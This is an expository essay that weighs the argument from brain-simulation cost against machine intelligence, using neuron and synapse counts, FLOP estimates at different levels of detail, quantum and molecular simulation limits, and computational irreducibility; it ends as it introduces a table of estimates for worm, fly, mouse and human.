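# The cost of simulating brains and what it implies for machine intelligence

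## The argument from simulation cost and the terms it uses

The argument from simulation cost is an argument against machines ever matching the human brain. It starts from the fact that a computer may need far more time, memory and energy to calculate exactly what a piece of matter will do next than the matter uses in doing it. The brain is an extremely complicated piece of matter. If a machine can think only by calculating what a brain would do, and if that calculation is beyond any computer people could build, then no machine will think as well as a person.

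Some published versions of the argument are based on energy use, and others on the number of arithmetic operations or the amount of memory needed. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023), Stiefel and Coggan argued that present semiconductor technology is a "significant if not insurmountable barrier" to any artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broad intellectual ability, because such a system would use energy orders of magnitude less efficiently than a brain does. Judging any version of the argument requires a rough picture of the brain and of what computers do when they simulate something.

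### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron, the brain's signalling cell, receives signals from other neurons, which raise or lower the voltage across its outer membrane. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down its output fibre. The spike reaches other neurons at synapses, junctions where the sending cell usually releases a chemical that changes the voltage of the receiving cell. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, and most neuroscientists think that learning and memory depend on these changes.

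*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives about 86 billion neurons for the human brain. About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet. Estimates of the number of synapses range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The firmest estimate is for the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex and has 164 trillion synapses, give or take 17%. Human neurons in the cortex and hippocampus typically average between 0.5 and 4 spikes per second at rest, though some cortical neurons may average 10 to 20 or more during a task.

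The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Luis Bettencourt, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, put the figure at 20 to 30 watts in Scientific American's *Too Hard for Science?* and compared it with the megawatts that a supercomputer drew at the time. The fastest one performed 2.57 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. El Capitan, a more recent supercomputer, performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸, so a megawatt now supports far more arithmetic than it did then.

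### What a simulation is and what it costs

A computer simulation is a program that tracks how a system changes over time. It stores numbers that describe the system at one moment, applies a rule to calculate the numbers for a slightly later moment, and repeats. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest models of a neuron, the changing state is a single number, the membrane voltage. At each step, often a tenth of a millisecond, the program adds the incoming current and lets some of the voltage leak away. If the voltage has then passed a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage.

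That model omits nearly everything inside the cell. An exact simulation includes everything that affects the result, and computes a physical system's step-by-step behaviour from the laws that govern its parts. An emulation reproduces only the features of a system that matter for its function. For example, a laptop emulates an old console when it runs a game written for that console. Its software carries out the old processor's instructions but does not reproduce the heat or colour of the old chips. Both kinds of model have a level of detail, which is the smallest part they represent, such as a molecule, a patch of membrane, a whole neuron or a brain region.

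The meaning of "simulation" varies across the literature, sometimes confusingly. Zanichelli and colleagues use "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs by any means, and "emulation" for one that also implements the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. They take the distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A "simulation" in their sense can therefore require much less computation than an exact simulation.

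The usual unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on a pair of numbers. FLOP/s, the number of such operations per second, measures both a computer's speed and the speed a simulation needs to run in real time. By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, an integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 FLOP per simulated millisecond. For 86 billion neurons, that is between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, not counting synapses, which often take more computation than the neurons do. A slower computer can still run the simulation, but one that is a hundred times too slow takes a hundred seconds to simulate one second of brain activity.

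Memory sets a separate limit, since the machine has to hold the whole state of the model at once. Storing one four-byte number for each synapse in the neocortex would take about 650 terabytes, and realistic synapse models need several numbers per synapse. The processors must also fetch those numbers and exchange results with one another. For models the size of a mammal's brain, Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of raw arithmetic. The remaining requirement is energy, which is the power the computer draws multiplied by the time it runs.

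### Hard problems in computing

Computer scientists call a problem intractable when a computer could solve it in principle, but the resources required grow too fast with the size of the problem for anyone to supply them. If each added item doubles the work, twenty items take about a million steps and a hundred take about 10³⁰, which would take a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps per second about 40,000 years. A problem is usually called tractable if the work grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square. A large number of operations alone does not make a problem intractable. If simulating one brain took 10³⁰ operations and simulating two took twice that, the task would be far beyond present machines but still tractable in the technical sense.

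"NP-hard" is a more specific label. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof of a "yes" answer. One example is whether a salesman can visit every town on a list within a given mileage, since a proposed route is easy to check even if finding one is hard. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-hard problem or proved that none exists.

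NP-hardness concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs of each size. Typical inputs can be far easier. The simplex method, a standard tool for planning production and transport, can take a number of steps that doubles with each added variable on contrived inputs, yet it finishes quickly on most of the problems businesses use it for. A proof of NP-hardness therefore doesn't show how hard the cases that arise in practice are. This matters for the theorem by Iris van Rooij and colleagues about learning human-like behaviour from data.

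### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a compact statement of the view under attack. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, was asking whether intelligent machines would go on to design still more intelligent ones, and he first needed a reason to expect machines of human level at all. One of the reasons he offered was the emulation argument. In paraphrase:

- (i) The brain is a machine.
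- (ii) People will be able to emulate that machine before long.
- (iii) An emulation of it would bring about AI.
- (iv) So, unless something intervenes, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. Chalmers uses "defeaters" to mean things that might intervene, including disasters, a lack of interest and deliberate prevention.

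He supports (i) with the biological observation that every organ appears to be a complex system of parts whose behaviour and interactions follow laws. For (ii), he argues that we can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, and can emulate any machine by doing so. He adds that science keeps getting better at simulating biological machines and that he sees no limit to this progress. For (iii), he relies largely on definitions. He defines an emulation as something that reproduces the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour, and he measures intelligence by behaviour.

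Several well-known objections to machine intelligence would apply even if computers had unlimited resources. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could ever emulate human thought. John Searle and Ned Block argued that a successful emulation might still have no mind. A critic who argues from cost can grant that the brain is a machine, that its laws are computable and that a working emulation would be intelligent. The critic can still object that (ii) does not follow, because showing that a close simulation is possible in principle does not show how much computation it would take.

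Chalmers leaves some room for the objection in a footnote, where he remarks that a shortage of resources could count either as an unfavourable circumstance that keeps people from using a capacity or as a sign that they never had it. But he thought the biggest bottleneck was software rather than hardware, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. When he describes brain emulation as a practical route to AI, he speaks of simulating the brain neuron by neuron, which is vastly coarser than simulating its microphysics. The cost of simulating every molecule counts against that project only if a neuron-by-neuron model would fail to think.

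### The premises

Set out in full, the argument has three premises.

1. Exact simulation of a brain costs more than any feasible computer can supply.
2. The brain's cognition depends on those physical processes in detail.
3. A machine can match that cognition only by reproducing the processes.

**Conclusion:** brain-equivalent AI is infeasible.

Cognition covers perceiving, remembering, reasoning, planning and using language. A feasible computer is one that people could build and power. Brain-equivalent AI is a machine that performs human cognitive tasks at least as well as a human brain does, however it works inside. The argument does not depend on whether a simulated mind would be conscious. Chalmers also sets that question aside, by judging intelligence on a system's outputs.

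Premise 1 is about physics and computers, and it has no consequences for AI until something connects it to thinking. It concerns everything that a crude model of the brain leaves out. The number of neurons alone cannot make it true, because a team at Fudan University has already run a crude model of all 86 billion, at about 1/120 of real speed (Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*).

Premise 2 rules out saving computation by simulating the brain in less detail. If thinking depended only on the pattern of spikes, for example, and the chemistry beneath could vary without changing that pattern much, an emulation could skip the chemistry and premise 1 would no longer matter. An essay in The New Atlantis on early brain simulations leaves open whether small errors in modelling the brain's basic units would average out as noise or add up to wildly different behaviour, as small but regular faults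 in a computer's processor can. The journalist Timothy B. Lee and the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta have each defended something close to premise 2, and the economist Robin Hanson has argued against it.

Premise 3 extends the argument from brains to machines in general. The roboticist Alan Winfield comes close to asserting it in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence, the singularity*, where he writes that artefacts with the general competencies of humans "would literally be simulations of humans". Schons, by contrast, compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and metal frames, without copying the feathers and muscles of birds. On that analogy, premise 2 could be true and premise 3 false, since a bird's flight may depend on the fine details of its feathers even though not every flying machine needs feathers. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of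 the brain and AI*, makes the corresponding point about energy. The energy a newly designed AI uses might depend on processing higher-level representations, and so have little to do with the energy used by billions of neural firings.

Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion applies only to machines that work by computing what a brain would do. Someone might instead build a device, perhaps partly out of living tissue, in which the relevant processes physically take place, and premise 1 doesn't cover the resources that would require. Chalmers uses this point against Penrose: if thought depends on special quantum processes, engineers may be able to build artificial systems that exploit them. Stiefel and Coggan accept a similar limit on their own argument. They call artificial superintelligence highly unlikely in the foreseeable future on current computer architectures, and they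 name imitating biology as one possible way around the problem.

### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

Writers on this subject move between three claims of very different strength.

**Copying a particular brain is infeasible.** This claim is about whole brain emulation, which Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes as scanning a particular brain and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Such a copy must carry over the person's memories and habits, not just general competence. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent an answer. A true copy would either retrieve the memory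 or report that it had none. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to rule out such a copy on a computer, without premise 3.

**Human-like AI is infeasible.** A machine could have the full range of human abilities without being a copy of anyone, and the numbered argument is meant to exclude this possibility. Whether it succeeds depends on premise 3. Showing that brains require too many resources to simulate would not be enough, because it would defeat only Chalmers's emulation argument. He also lists machine learning, artificial evolution and, with less confidence, direct programming as routes to AI. Separately, he argues that because evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too.

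**Any machine intelligence is infeasible.** This conclusion does not follow from the three premises, because premise 3 concerns only what it takes to match the brain. An intelligent machine need not have the human mix of abilities. It might be far better than people at mathematics and very bad at reading facial expressions. To reach the conclusion, a critic would have to show that every kind of intelligence needs brain-like processes, or as much computation as those processes require. If skill at a single demanding task counts as intelligence, the conclusion is already false, because programs overtook the best human players at chess and Go without simulating biological neurons.

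## Why exact simulation of physical processes is expensive

The exact simulation in premise 1 requires so much computation for several reasons, not all of which apply at the same level of detail. The most severe is exponential growth, which arises when a simulation has to follow the joint quantum state of many particles. A simulation that treats atoms as small charged balls avoids this growth but still needs an enormous amount of computation.

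### Quantum states

In *Simulating Physics with Computers*, the physicist Richard Feynman (1982) asked whether a computer could do "exactly the same as nature", rather than find the usual approximate solutions of physical equations. He required that the number of parts in the computer grow only in proportion to the space and time it simulates. Simulating twice as much space may take twice as many parts, but a computer that needs exponentially more parts as the simulated space grows does not meet this requirement.

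Classical physics, which describes everyday objects, more or less satisfies the rule. The state of a classical system is a list of every particle's position and velocity, so doubling the number of particles doubles the length of the list. A quantum state instead assigns a number, called an amplitude, to every possible arrangement of all the particles. The amplitudes determine how likely a measurement is to find each arrangement. If each of R particles can be in any of N places, there are N^R arrangements.

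The simplest case is a particle with two states, such as an electron whose spin points up or down. One such particle has two amplitudes. Two particles have four, because the possible arrangements are up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down. Each additional particle doubles the number, so n particles have 2ⁿ amplitudes. Describing fifty particles takes about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, which would fill roughly 18 petabytes of memory. Describing three hundred takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10⁸⁰.

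Feynman pointed out that ordinary probabilities cause the same explosion if a program stores the probability of every arrangement. In the classical case, the program can avoid this by drawing random numbers to follow a single path, with each outcome as likely as it is in nature. Over many runs this gives the right frequencies, though it will not reproduce what a particular system did on a particular occasion. Feynman considered this good enough, since nobody can predict the individual outcome in nature either.

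He then showed that this method fails for quantum systems if the computer is classical and local, meaning that each part responds only to its neighbours. His example was two photons that leave one atom in opposite directions, each entering a crystal that sends it one of two ways. When the crystals are at the same angle, the photons always behave alike. When the angles differ by 30 degrees, photons that each carry their own instructions can agree at most two-thirds of the time. Quantum theory predicts that they agree three-quarters of the time, and experiments confirm it. An ordinary computer can still calculate this figure from the amplitudes, but no known method can do the same for every quantum system without the amount of computation growing exponentially with the system's size.

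### Quantum chemistry

In chemistry, the particles that are hard to simulate are the electrons, which hold atoms together in molecules. A water molecule has ten electrons. On a very crude grid, with ten points in each direction, each electron has 1,000 possible positions, and the ten together have 10³⁰ arrangements. Adding a second water molecule raises the number to 10⁶⁰.

Chemists therefore use approximations in which the work grows as a power of the number of electrons. For CCSD(T), which they often treat as the standard of accuracy, it grows as roughly the seventh power, so a molecule ten times as large takes about ten million times the work. Density functional theory (DFT) takes much less work. It replaces the joint state of all the electrons with their density at each point in space, and in its usual form the work grows as the cube of the molecule's size, but chemists have to approximate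 part of the effect that electrons have on one another.

Computation does not always have to grow with the cube of a system's size. In most materials an electron responds mainly to its immediate surroundings, so a program can divide a large system into pieces and keep the computation proportional to the system's size. *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026) reports a calculation of this kind. Training a program on DFT results to predict the force on each atom directly also reduces computation. Liu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Foundation-Model Supervision of Distilled Potentials for Million-Atom Molecular Dynamics*, evaluated a model of this type on up to 28.6 million atoms with a single graphics processor. The steep growth therefore comes from requiring high accuracy, and a simulation that tolerates some error in the forces can avoid most of it.

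### Time steps

Molecular dynamics simplifies further, usually by leaving the electrons out. It gives each atom a position, a velocity and a charge, and calculates the forces using a force field. *Engineering Supercomputing Platforms for Biomolecular Applications* (2025) describes force fields as lookup tables of interaction energies from quantum chemistry. At every step, the program adds up the forces on each atom and moves the atom a very short distance.

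The time steps have to be short because atoms move fast. A hydrogen atom bonded to oxygen vibrates about once every ten femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). If a step covers too much of that vibration, errors build up and the simulated molecule flies apart. *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (2025), which concerns a widely used molecular dynamics program, gives about a femtosecond as the typical step and milliseconds as a typical timescale in biology. Simulating a nerve cell's spike, which lasts about a millisecond, therefore takes around 10¹² steps.

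Adding processors helps only up to a point, because they can divide the atoms within a step, but each step must wait for the previous one to finish. *Scaling Molecular Dynamics with ab initio Accuracy to 149 Nanoseconds per Day* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports using 12,000 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to run a program with nearly quantum accuracy about 32 times faster than before. At 149 nanoseconds per day, simulating a millisecond would still take 18 years. A week would cover about one microsecond, although the abstract mentions millisecond simulations within a week.

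### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. When two gas molecules collide, a tiny change in where they touch alters the directions they leave in, and the next collision enlarges the difference. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about 10²⁵ air molecules, whose paths become unpredictable after a few collisions.

Suppose that errors in a simulated liquid double every picosecond, or 10⁻¹² seconds. Computers commonly store numbers to 53 binary digits, so the simulation would lose the true path after about 50 picoseconds. Following it for a millisecond, or a billion doublings, would require about a billion binary digits for each coordinate. Somebody would also have to measure the starting positions and velocities that precisely, which is impossible under quantum mechanics.

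Producing typical behaviour takes far less computation than predicting one exact trajectory. The air in the office has the same pressure and temperature whichever way its molecules bounce, and a simulation with rounding errors can get both right. Researchers in molecular dynamics rely on this. *Biomolecular interactions modulate macromolecular structure and dynamics* reports a simulation of part of a bacterium's interior. The simulation covered only 20 nanoseconds, but the researchers obtained useful statistics by averaging over many copies of the same molecules in different surroundings.

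A brain simulation only needs to produce typical behaviour. Even a copy of a particular person only has to do things she might well have done, without predicting which of them she will actually do. Chaos, which makes small errors grow, therefore makes forecasting a brain much harder than simulating one. Errors in the simulation's rules still matter, however. Rounding errors may push a simulated neuron onto a different but equally normal path, whereas a wrong rule for its ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane, could make all its paths abnormal.

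### A neuron, atom by atom

A rough calculation shows how large the numbers become even without exact quantum states or exact trajectories. Take a neuron with a volume of 6,000 cubic micrometres, the figure that the online essay *The Ferocious Complexity Of The Cell* assumes. It holds about 6 × 10¹⁴ atoms. With 10¹⁵ steps per simulated second and 1,000 operations per atom at each step, a real-time simulation needs:

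6 × 10¹⁴ atoms × 10¹⁵ steps per second × 1,000 operations = 6 × 10³² FLOP/s

For 86 billion neurons the total is about 5 × 10⁴³ FLOP/s. Each input deserves a check.

**Atoms.** The essay gives 175 trillion atoms per neuron, but it divides the mass of the cell by the mass of a water molecule, so the result is a count of molecules. A neuron of that size made of water would contain about 2 × 10¹⁴ molecules, or 6 × 10¹⁴ atoms at three per molecule. The bacterial simulation provides an independent check. It had 103 million atoms in a cube 100 nanometres across, or about 10¹¹ per cubic micrometre, which gives the same total for the neuron.

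If all 86 billion neurons had this volume, they would fill about 520 cubic centimetres, or some 40% of a typical human brain. The volume is reasonable as an average, though neurons vary greatly in size and most of those in the cerebellum are tiny. A complete simulation would also have to include the other cells, blood vessels and fluid that make up the rest of the brain, which would raise the total about two and a half times.

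A time step of one femtosecond is standard. Some programs hold the fastest bonds rigid and take steps of two femtoseconds or slightly more, which roughly halves the computation.

The figure of 1,000 operations is low. Simulations commonly calculate forces directly between atoms within a nanometre of each other, and at the density of the bacterial model, each atom has about 420 others within that distance. If the program counts each pair once and uses a few dozen operations per pair, the total is closer to 10,000 operations per atom. Calculating forces more accurately takes even more computation. Liu and colleagues report that a more accurate family of trained models, in its standard form, runs about a hundred times slower per atom than a simpler family.

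| How the program calculates forces | Operations per atom per step | One neuron (FLOP/s) | 86 billion neurons (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption in the example | 1,000 | 6 × 10³² | 5 × 10⁴³ |
| Ordinary force field | about 10,000 | 6 × 10³³ | 5 × 10⁴⁴ |

Even at 1,000 operations per atom per step, the supercomputer El Capitan would need about 11 million years to simulate one second of one neuron. Storing the position and velocity of every atom in the cell would take around 14 petabytes.

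Those figures hold only if the work divides perfectly among processors, which it would not. To run in real time, a machine would have to finish a step every femtosecond, and light travels only 0.3 micrometres in that time. Processor clocks tick a few billion times a second, which is hundreds of thousands of times too slow. A conventional machine taking femtosecond steps would run far behind the real neuron, however many processors it had.

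Actual simulations are still far from modeling a whole neuron atom by atom. *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (2026) simulated 1.3 trillion atoms, with up to about 65 million on each of 20,480 supercomputer nodes. That is about 1/450 of the number in the example neuron, and the material was a magnetic crystal, which is much more regular than a cell.

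Biological models are smaller. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of a bacterium that biologists had stripped down to 493 genes. The cell is 400 nanometres across, so the example neuron has about 180,000 times its volume. To reduce computation, the team used one bead for up to four heavy atoms and their attached hydrogens, which speeds up a simulation about a thousandfold. The model had 561 million beads in place of more than six billion atoms, but the team could not yet run it because the standard software had trouble with so many particles. A 2026 follow-up, *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy*, describes a version with half the cell's diameter, which makes the computation more manageable.

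### Computational irreducibility

A better method might skip most of the steps. For an idealised orbit, astronomers can use a formula to calculate where a planet will be next year without working through every day in between. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued that many systems allow no such shortcut.

Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, called a process computationally irreducible if the only general way to learn its outcome is to watch it or simulate it step by step. He reasoned that a shortcut requires a more sophisticated computation than the system's own. Some physical systems can act as universal computers, which can run any program. No computer can be more sophisticated than that, so no shortcut can reliably predict what such a system will do. His examples of such systems include electric circuits and networks of chemical reactions,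 and he expected irreducibility to be common in physics.

Irreducibility differs from chaos. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram explains that chaos prevents prediction when people lack complete information about the starting state, whereas an irreducible process takes the same work to predict even if they know everything about it. He also suspects, without proof, that human trains of thought are often irreducible (just before the section *Undecidability and Intractability*).

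Wolfram's best-known examples are the elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. At every tick, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered 0 to 255. Some rules quickly lead to a blank row or a repeating pattern, while others keep producing what looks like noise. Rule 110 can act as a universal computer and is therefore irreducible.

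In 2004, Israeli and Goldenfeld replied in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that physicists seldom want to know every detail. They tested whether the 256 rules become simpler when viewed coarsely. They grouped the cells into blocks of N, replaced each block with one coarse cell by a recipe that discards information, and looked for a new rule that the coarse cells obey. They required an exact match, so that for any starting row, running the original rule for N ticks and then coarsening gave the same row as coarsening first and running the new rule for one tick.

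They found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. They did not know whether they failed on the other 16 because of limited computing power or for some deeper reason. Rule 146, one of the 240, produces seemingly random patterns. But if each block of three cells is replaced by a single cell that is 1 only when all three are 1, the coarse cells follow rule 128, under which solid regions of 1s shrink at a steady rate.

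The result is weaker than the count of 240 suggests. Some of the coarse versions are about as complicated as the originals, and nobody had proved that rule 146 was irreducible. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule known to be irreducible, and the coarse version Israeli and Goldenfeld found for it is trivial. It marks only 01010 blocks, which rule 110 never generates, so the coarse row goes blank after one step and stays blank. The prediction is correct, but it leaves out all the moving structures that let rule 110 compute.

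Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, has a better example: another universal automaton, this one with 14 possible values per cell. Its designers left part of its rule unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps in a particular way to get a coarse version with four values, in which cells never change. This version tracks three kinds of lasting structure in the original and ignores the more complicated activity. They also argued from numerical experiments that almost all cellular automata have a coarse version at a large enough scale, although part of that evidence again involves the version that goes blank.

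Finding a coarse description can itself take a lot of computation. With blocks of N cells there are about 2^(2^N) recipes to try, and Israeli and Goldenfeld's search for links among the 256 rules stopped at N = 4. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) describes a program that abandons unpromising recipes early. It reached N = 7 on a laptop, while checking every recipe at that size would have taken around 10²⁷ years. It found 56 coarse versions that the earlier search had missed, but Song and Grochow could not prove that the list was complete. Failing to find a simpler description of a system is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

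Wolfram accepts that limited shortcuts exist even for rule 110, and he ends his 1985 paper by allowing that simpler computations may answer some questions about irreducible systems. A coarse description of the brain is useful only if it preserves the thinking, and the blank version of rule 110 shows that a coarse description can lose the computation. Even if trains of thought are irreducible, a machine can have one by going through the same steps. Irreducibility would only prevent the machine from reaching the conclusion without doing equivalent work.

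### The extended Church-Turing thesis

Irreducibility concerns how many steps a computation needs, not the resources a different kind of machine would need to carry them out, which are the subject of the extended Church-Turing thesis. According to the original thesis, named after the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can carry out any calculation that a step-by-step procedure can. Under the extended version, an ordinary computer, perhaps with a source of random numbers, can also simulate any physically possible computing device with at most a polynomial increase in resources.

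In his 1985 paper, Wolfram similarly wrote that universal computers of different designs seem to need resources that differ only polynomially, and that they should be able to simulate any physical system if a finite region of space holds only a finite amount of information. If the thesis is true and the brain is a computing device, simulating a brain does not take exponentially more resources than the brain uses. The simulation could still be impractical. If the work grows as the seventh power of the system's size, going from a molecule of ten atoms to the example neuron would multiply the work by about 10⁹⁶.

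Quantum computers are the main reason to doubt the extended thesis. Feynman suggested building a computer out of quantum parts, so that it would physically have the amplitudes instead of storing them as a list. He conjectured that one type of quantum machine could imitate any other quantum system, though he was not sure that his simplest design would work for particles such as electrons. In 1996 Seth Lloyd showed that the conjecture is correct for local systems, in which each part interacts directly with only a few others. Peter Shor had already found a quantum method for factoring large numbers in polynomial time, which no published method for ordinary computers can do. Laboratories have since run quantum sampling experiments designed to be infeasible for ordinary computers.

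Nobody has proved that ordinary computers cannot match quantum ones, but if they cannot, the extended thesis is false and "quantum computer" has to replace "ordinary computer" in its wording. This would give critics of machine intelligence only limited support. Exponential growth in computation would be an obstacle to emulating the brain only if thinking depended on joint quantum states of many particles, and even then a quantum computer might be able to run the emulation. It would have to be very large, since even with only one two-state particle per atom, the example neuron would require 6 × 10¹⁴ quantum bits.

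### How secure premise 1 is at the level of atoms

Simulating a whole brain atom by atom in real time would require a computer about 3 × 10²⁵ times as fast as El Capitan. If computers doubled in speed every two years and never met a physical limit, they would take about 170 years to reach that speed. At El Capitan's energy efficiency, the simulation would draw around 10³³ watts, about two million times the output of the Sun. Assuming longer time steps or smaller neurons would change these figures by a factor of about ten, which makes no practical difference. At this level of detail, premise 1 is true of any computer we could build with technology resembling today's.

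Premise 1 holds for exact simulation because the numbers are so large, even though the problem is tractable in the technical sense. With an ordinary force field, the computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms and the length of time simulated. It also falls very quickly as the level of detail gets coarser. An integrate-and-fire neuron takes at most about 40,000 FLOP/s, less than the atom-level neuron by a factor of more than 10²⁸. Published estimates for brain simulation fall at many points within that range, and whether premise 1 holds at any of them depends on how much of the physics the simulation has to keep.

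## What it costs to simulate a brain at each level of detail

Many models fall between a simulation of every atom and a network of integrate-and-fire neurons, keeping some of the brain's chemistry and dropping the rest. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) sorted them into eleven levels of detail and estimated the computing power needed to run most of them in real time. Their report, the roadmap mentioned earlier, grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford.

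### The roadmap's eleven levels

| Level | What the model represents | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing in functional modules, as in classic AI | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them | no estimate | 0.00003 |
| 3 | Groups of neurons, with their activity averaged over time | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 4 | Single neurons that spike, and synapses whose state changes | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
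| 5 | Pieces of each neuron, with their voltages, currents and ion channels | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6 | Level 5 plus concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| 7 | Level 6 plus concentrations of proteins, and the activity of genes | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| 8 | Level 7 plus the ways in which proteins join together | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
| 9 | Level 8 plus where in the cell these protein complexes are | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
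| 10 | Every molecule separately | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | no estimate | no estimate |

Zanichelli and colleagues give the roadmap's range as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, which covers levels 3 to 9 but leaves out level 10, whose 10⁴³ FLOP/s is close to the atom-by-atom estimate above. They also quote a top storage figure of 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, which comes from an error in the roadmap's appendix. The appendix assumes 10¹⁵ pieces of neuron with 14 one-byte values each, which comes to 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits.

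El Capitan, at 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, is more than fast enough for level 3 and roughly fast enough for level 4. Level 5 would take about 6,000 such machines, level 6 about six million and level 9 about 600 billion. If computers doubled in speed every two years, a single machine would reach level 5 in about 25 years, level 6 in 45 and level 9 in 78. Premise 1 is therefore false at level 3, doubtful at levels 4 and 5, and increasingly secure from level 6 onward.

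Sandberg and Bostrom extended the price trends of 2008 to forecast when a million dollars would buy a fast enough computer. They got 2019 to 2042 for level 4, 2033 to 2068 for level 5 and 2063 to 2119 for level 9. The earliest of these dates has passed, and a million dollars still doesn't buy enough computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical price of a top supercomputer at $600 million. At that rate, a million dollars buys about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, several hundred times too little for level 4.

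In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, most participants expected an emulation to need a level of detail between level 4 and level 6. Level 6 requires ten million times as much computing power as level 4, so even this broad agreement among experts did little to narrow the estimate of the computing power needed.

### How one row is calculated

Each FLOP/s figure is the number of parts in the model, times the number of operations each part takes per time step, times the number of time steps in a second. Level 5 is a good example because it is the first level that represents a neuron's shape.

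A neuron's branches are thin and leak current, so the voltage can vary along their length. A compartment model cuts the branches into short pieces, called compartments, and treats the voltage within each piece as uniform. Modellers usually make the pieces short enough that the voltage differs by only about 5% between neighbours. Pieces can be 100 to 200 micrometres long on a long unbranched stretch, but may have to be 10 micrometres or shorter where a neuron branches heavily.

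The calculation then runs as follows.

1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, rounding up from 86 billion.
2. Each neuron has about 10⁴ compartments, or roughly one per synapse, which makes 10¹⁵ in all.
3. Each compartment takes about 1,000 operations per time step.
4. A time step lasts a tenth of a millisecond, so there are 10⁴ steps per second.

10¹⁵ compartments × 10³ operations × 10⁴ steps per second = 10²² FLOP/s

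The third input goes back to the Hodgkin–Huxley equations of 1952, which treat the membrane as an electrical circuit in which each kind of ion channel is a resistance that varies with the voltage. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich counted about 1,200 operations per millisecond for these equations. A millisecond contains ten of the roadmap's time steps, so multiplying his figure by 10⁴ steps per second counts the steps within each millisecond twice. If the 1,200 operations are counted per millisecond instead, the total for level 5 is about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

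The roadmap's appendix estimates 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the same equations and number of compartments because it mistakenly treats operations per millisecond as operations per second. The inputs listed for level 4 are 10¹⁵ synapses, 10 operations and 1,000 steps per second, which multiply to 10¹⁹, not the printed 10¹⁸. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that their inputs were order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable".

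The number of compartments matters more than any of these errors. With five per neuron instead of 10,000, solving the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for all 86 billion neurons would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, not counting synapses, and El Capitan could do that arithmetic. A simpler neuron model can need even less computation. Izhikevich's takes 13 operations to simulate a neuron for one millisecond and, by his count, can reproduce 21 features of real neurons' firing, compared with 19 for Hodgkin–Huxley. But it imitates the pattern of spikes without representing the ion channels that produce it, so it would be no help if thinking depended on what the channels do between spikes.

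### Estimates for worm, fly, mouse and human

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated what it takes to run two models that span much of current practice, rather than choosing one level of detail. The simpler model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses that deliver a pulse of fixed shape. The more detailed one uses Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments and synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen after use. The table combines their estimates with figures from the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

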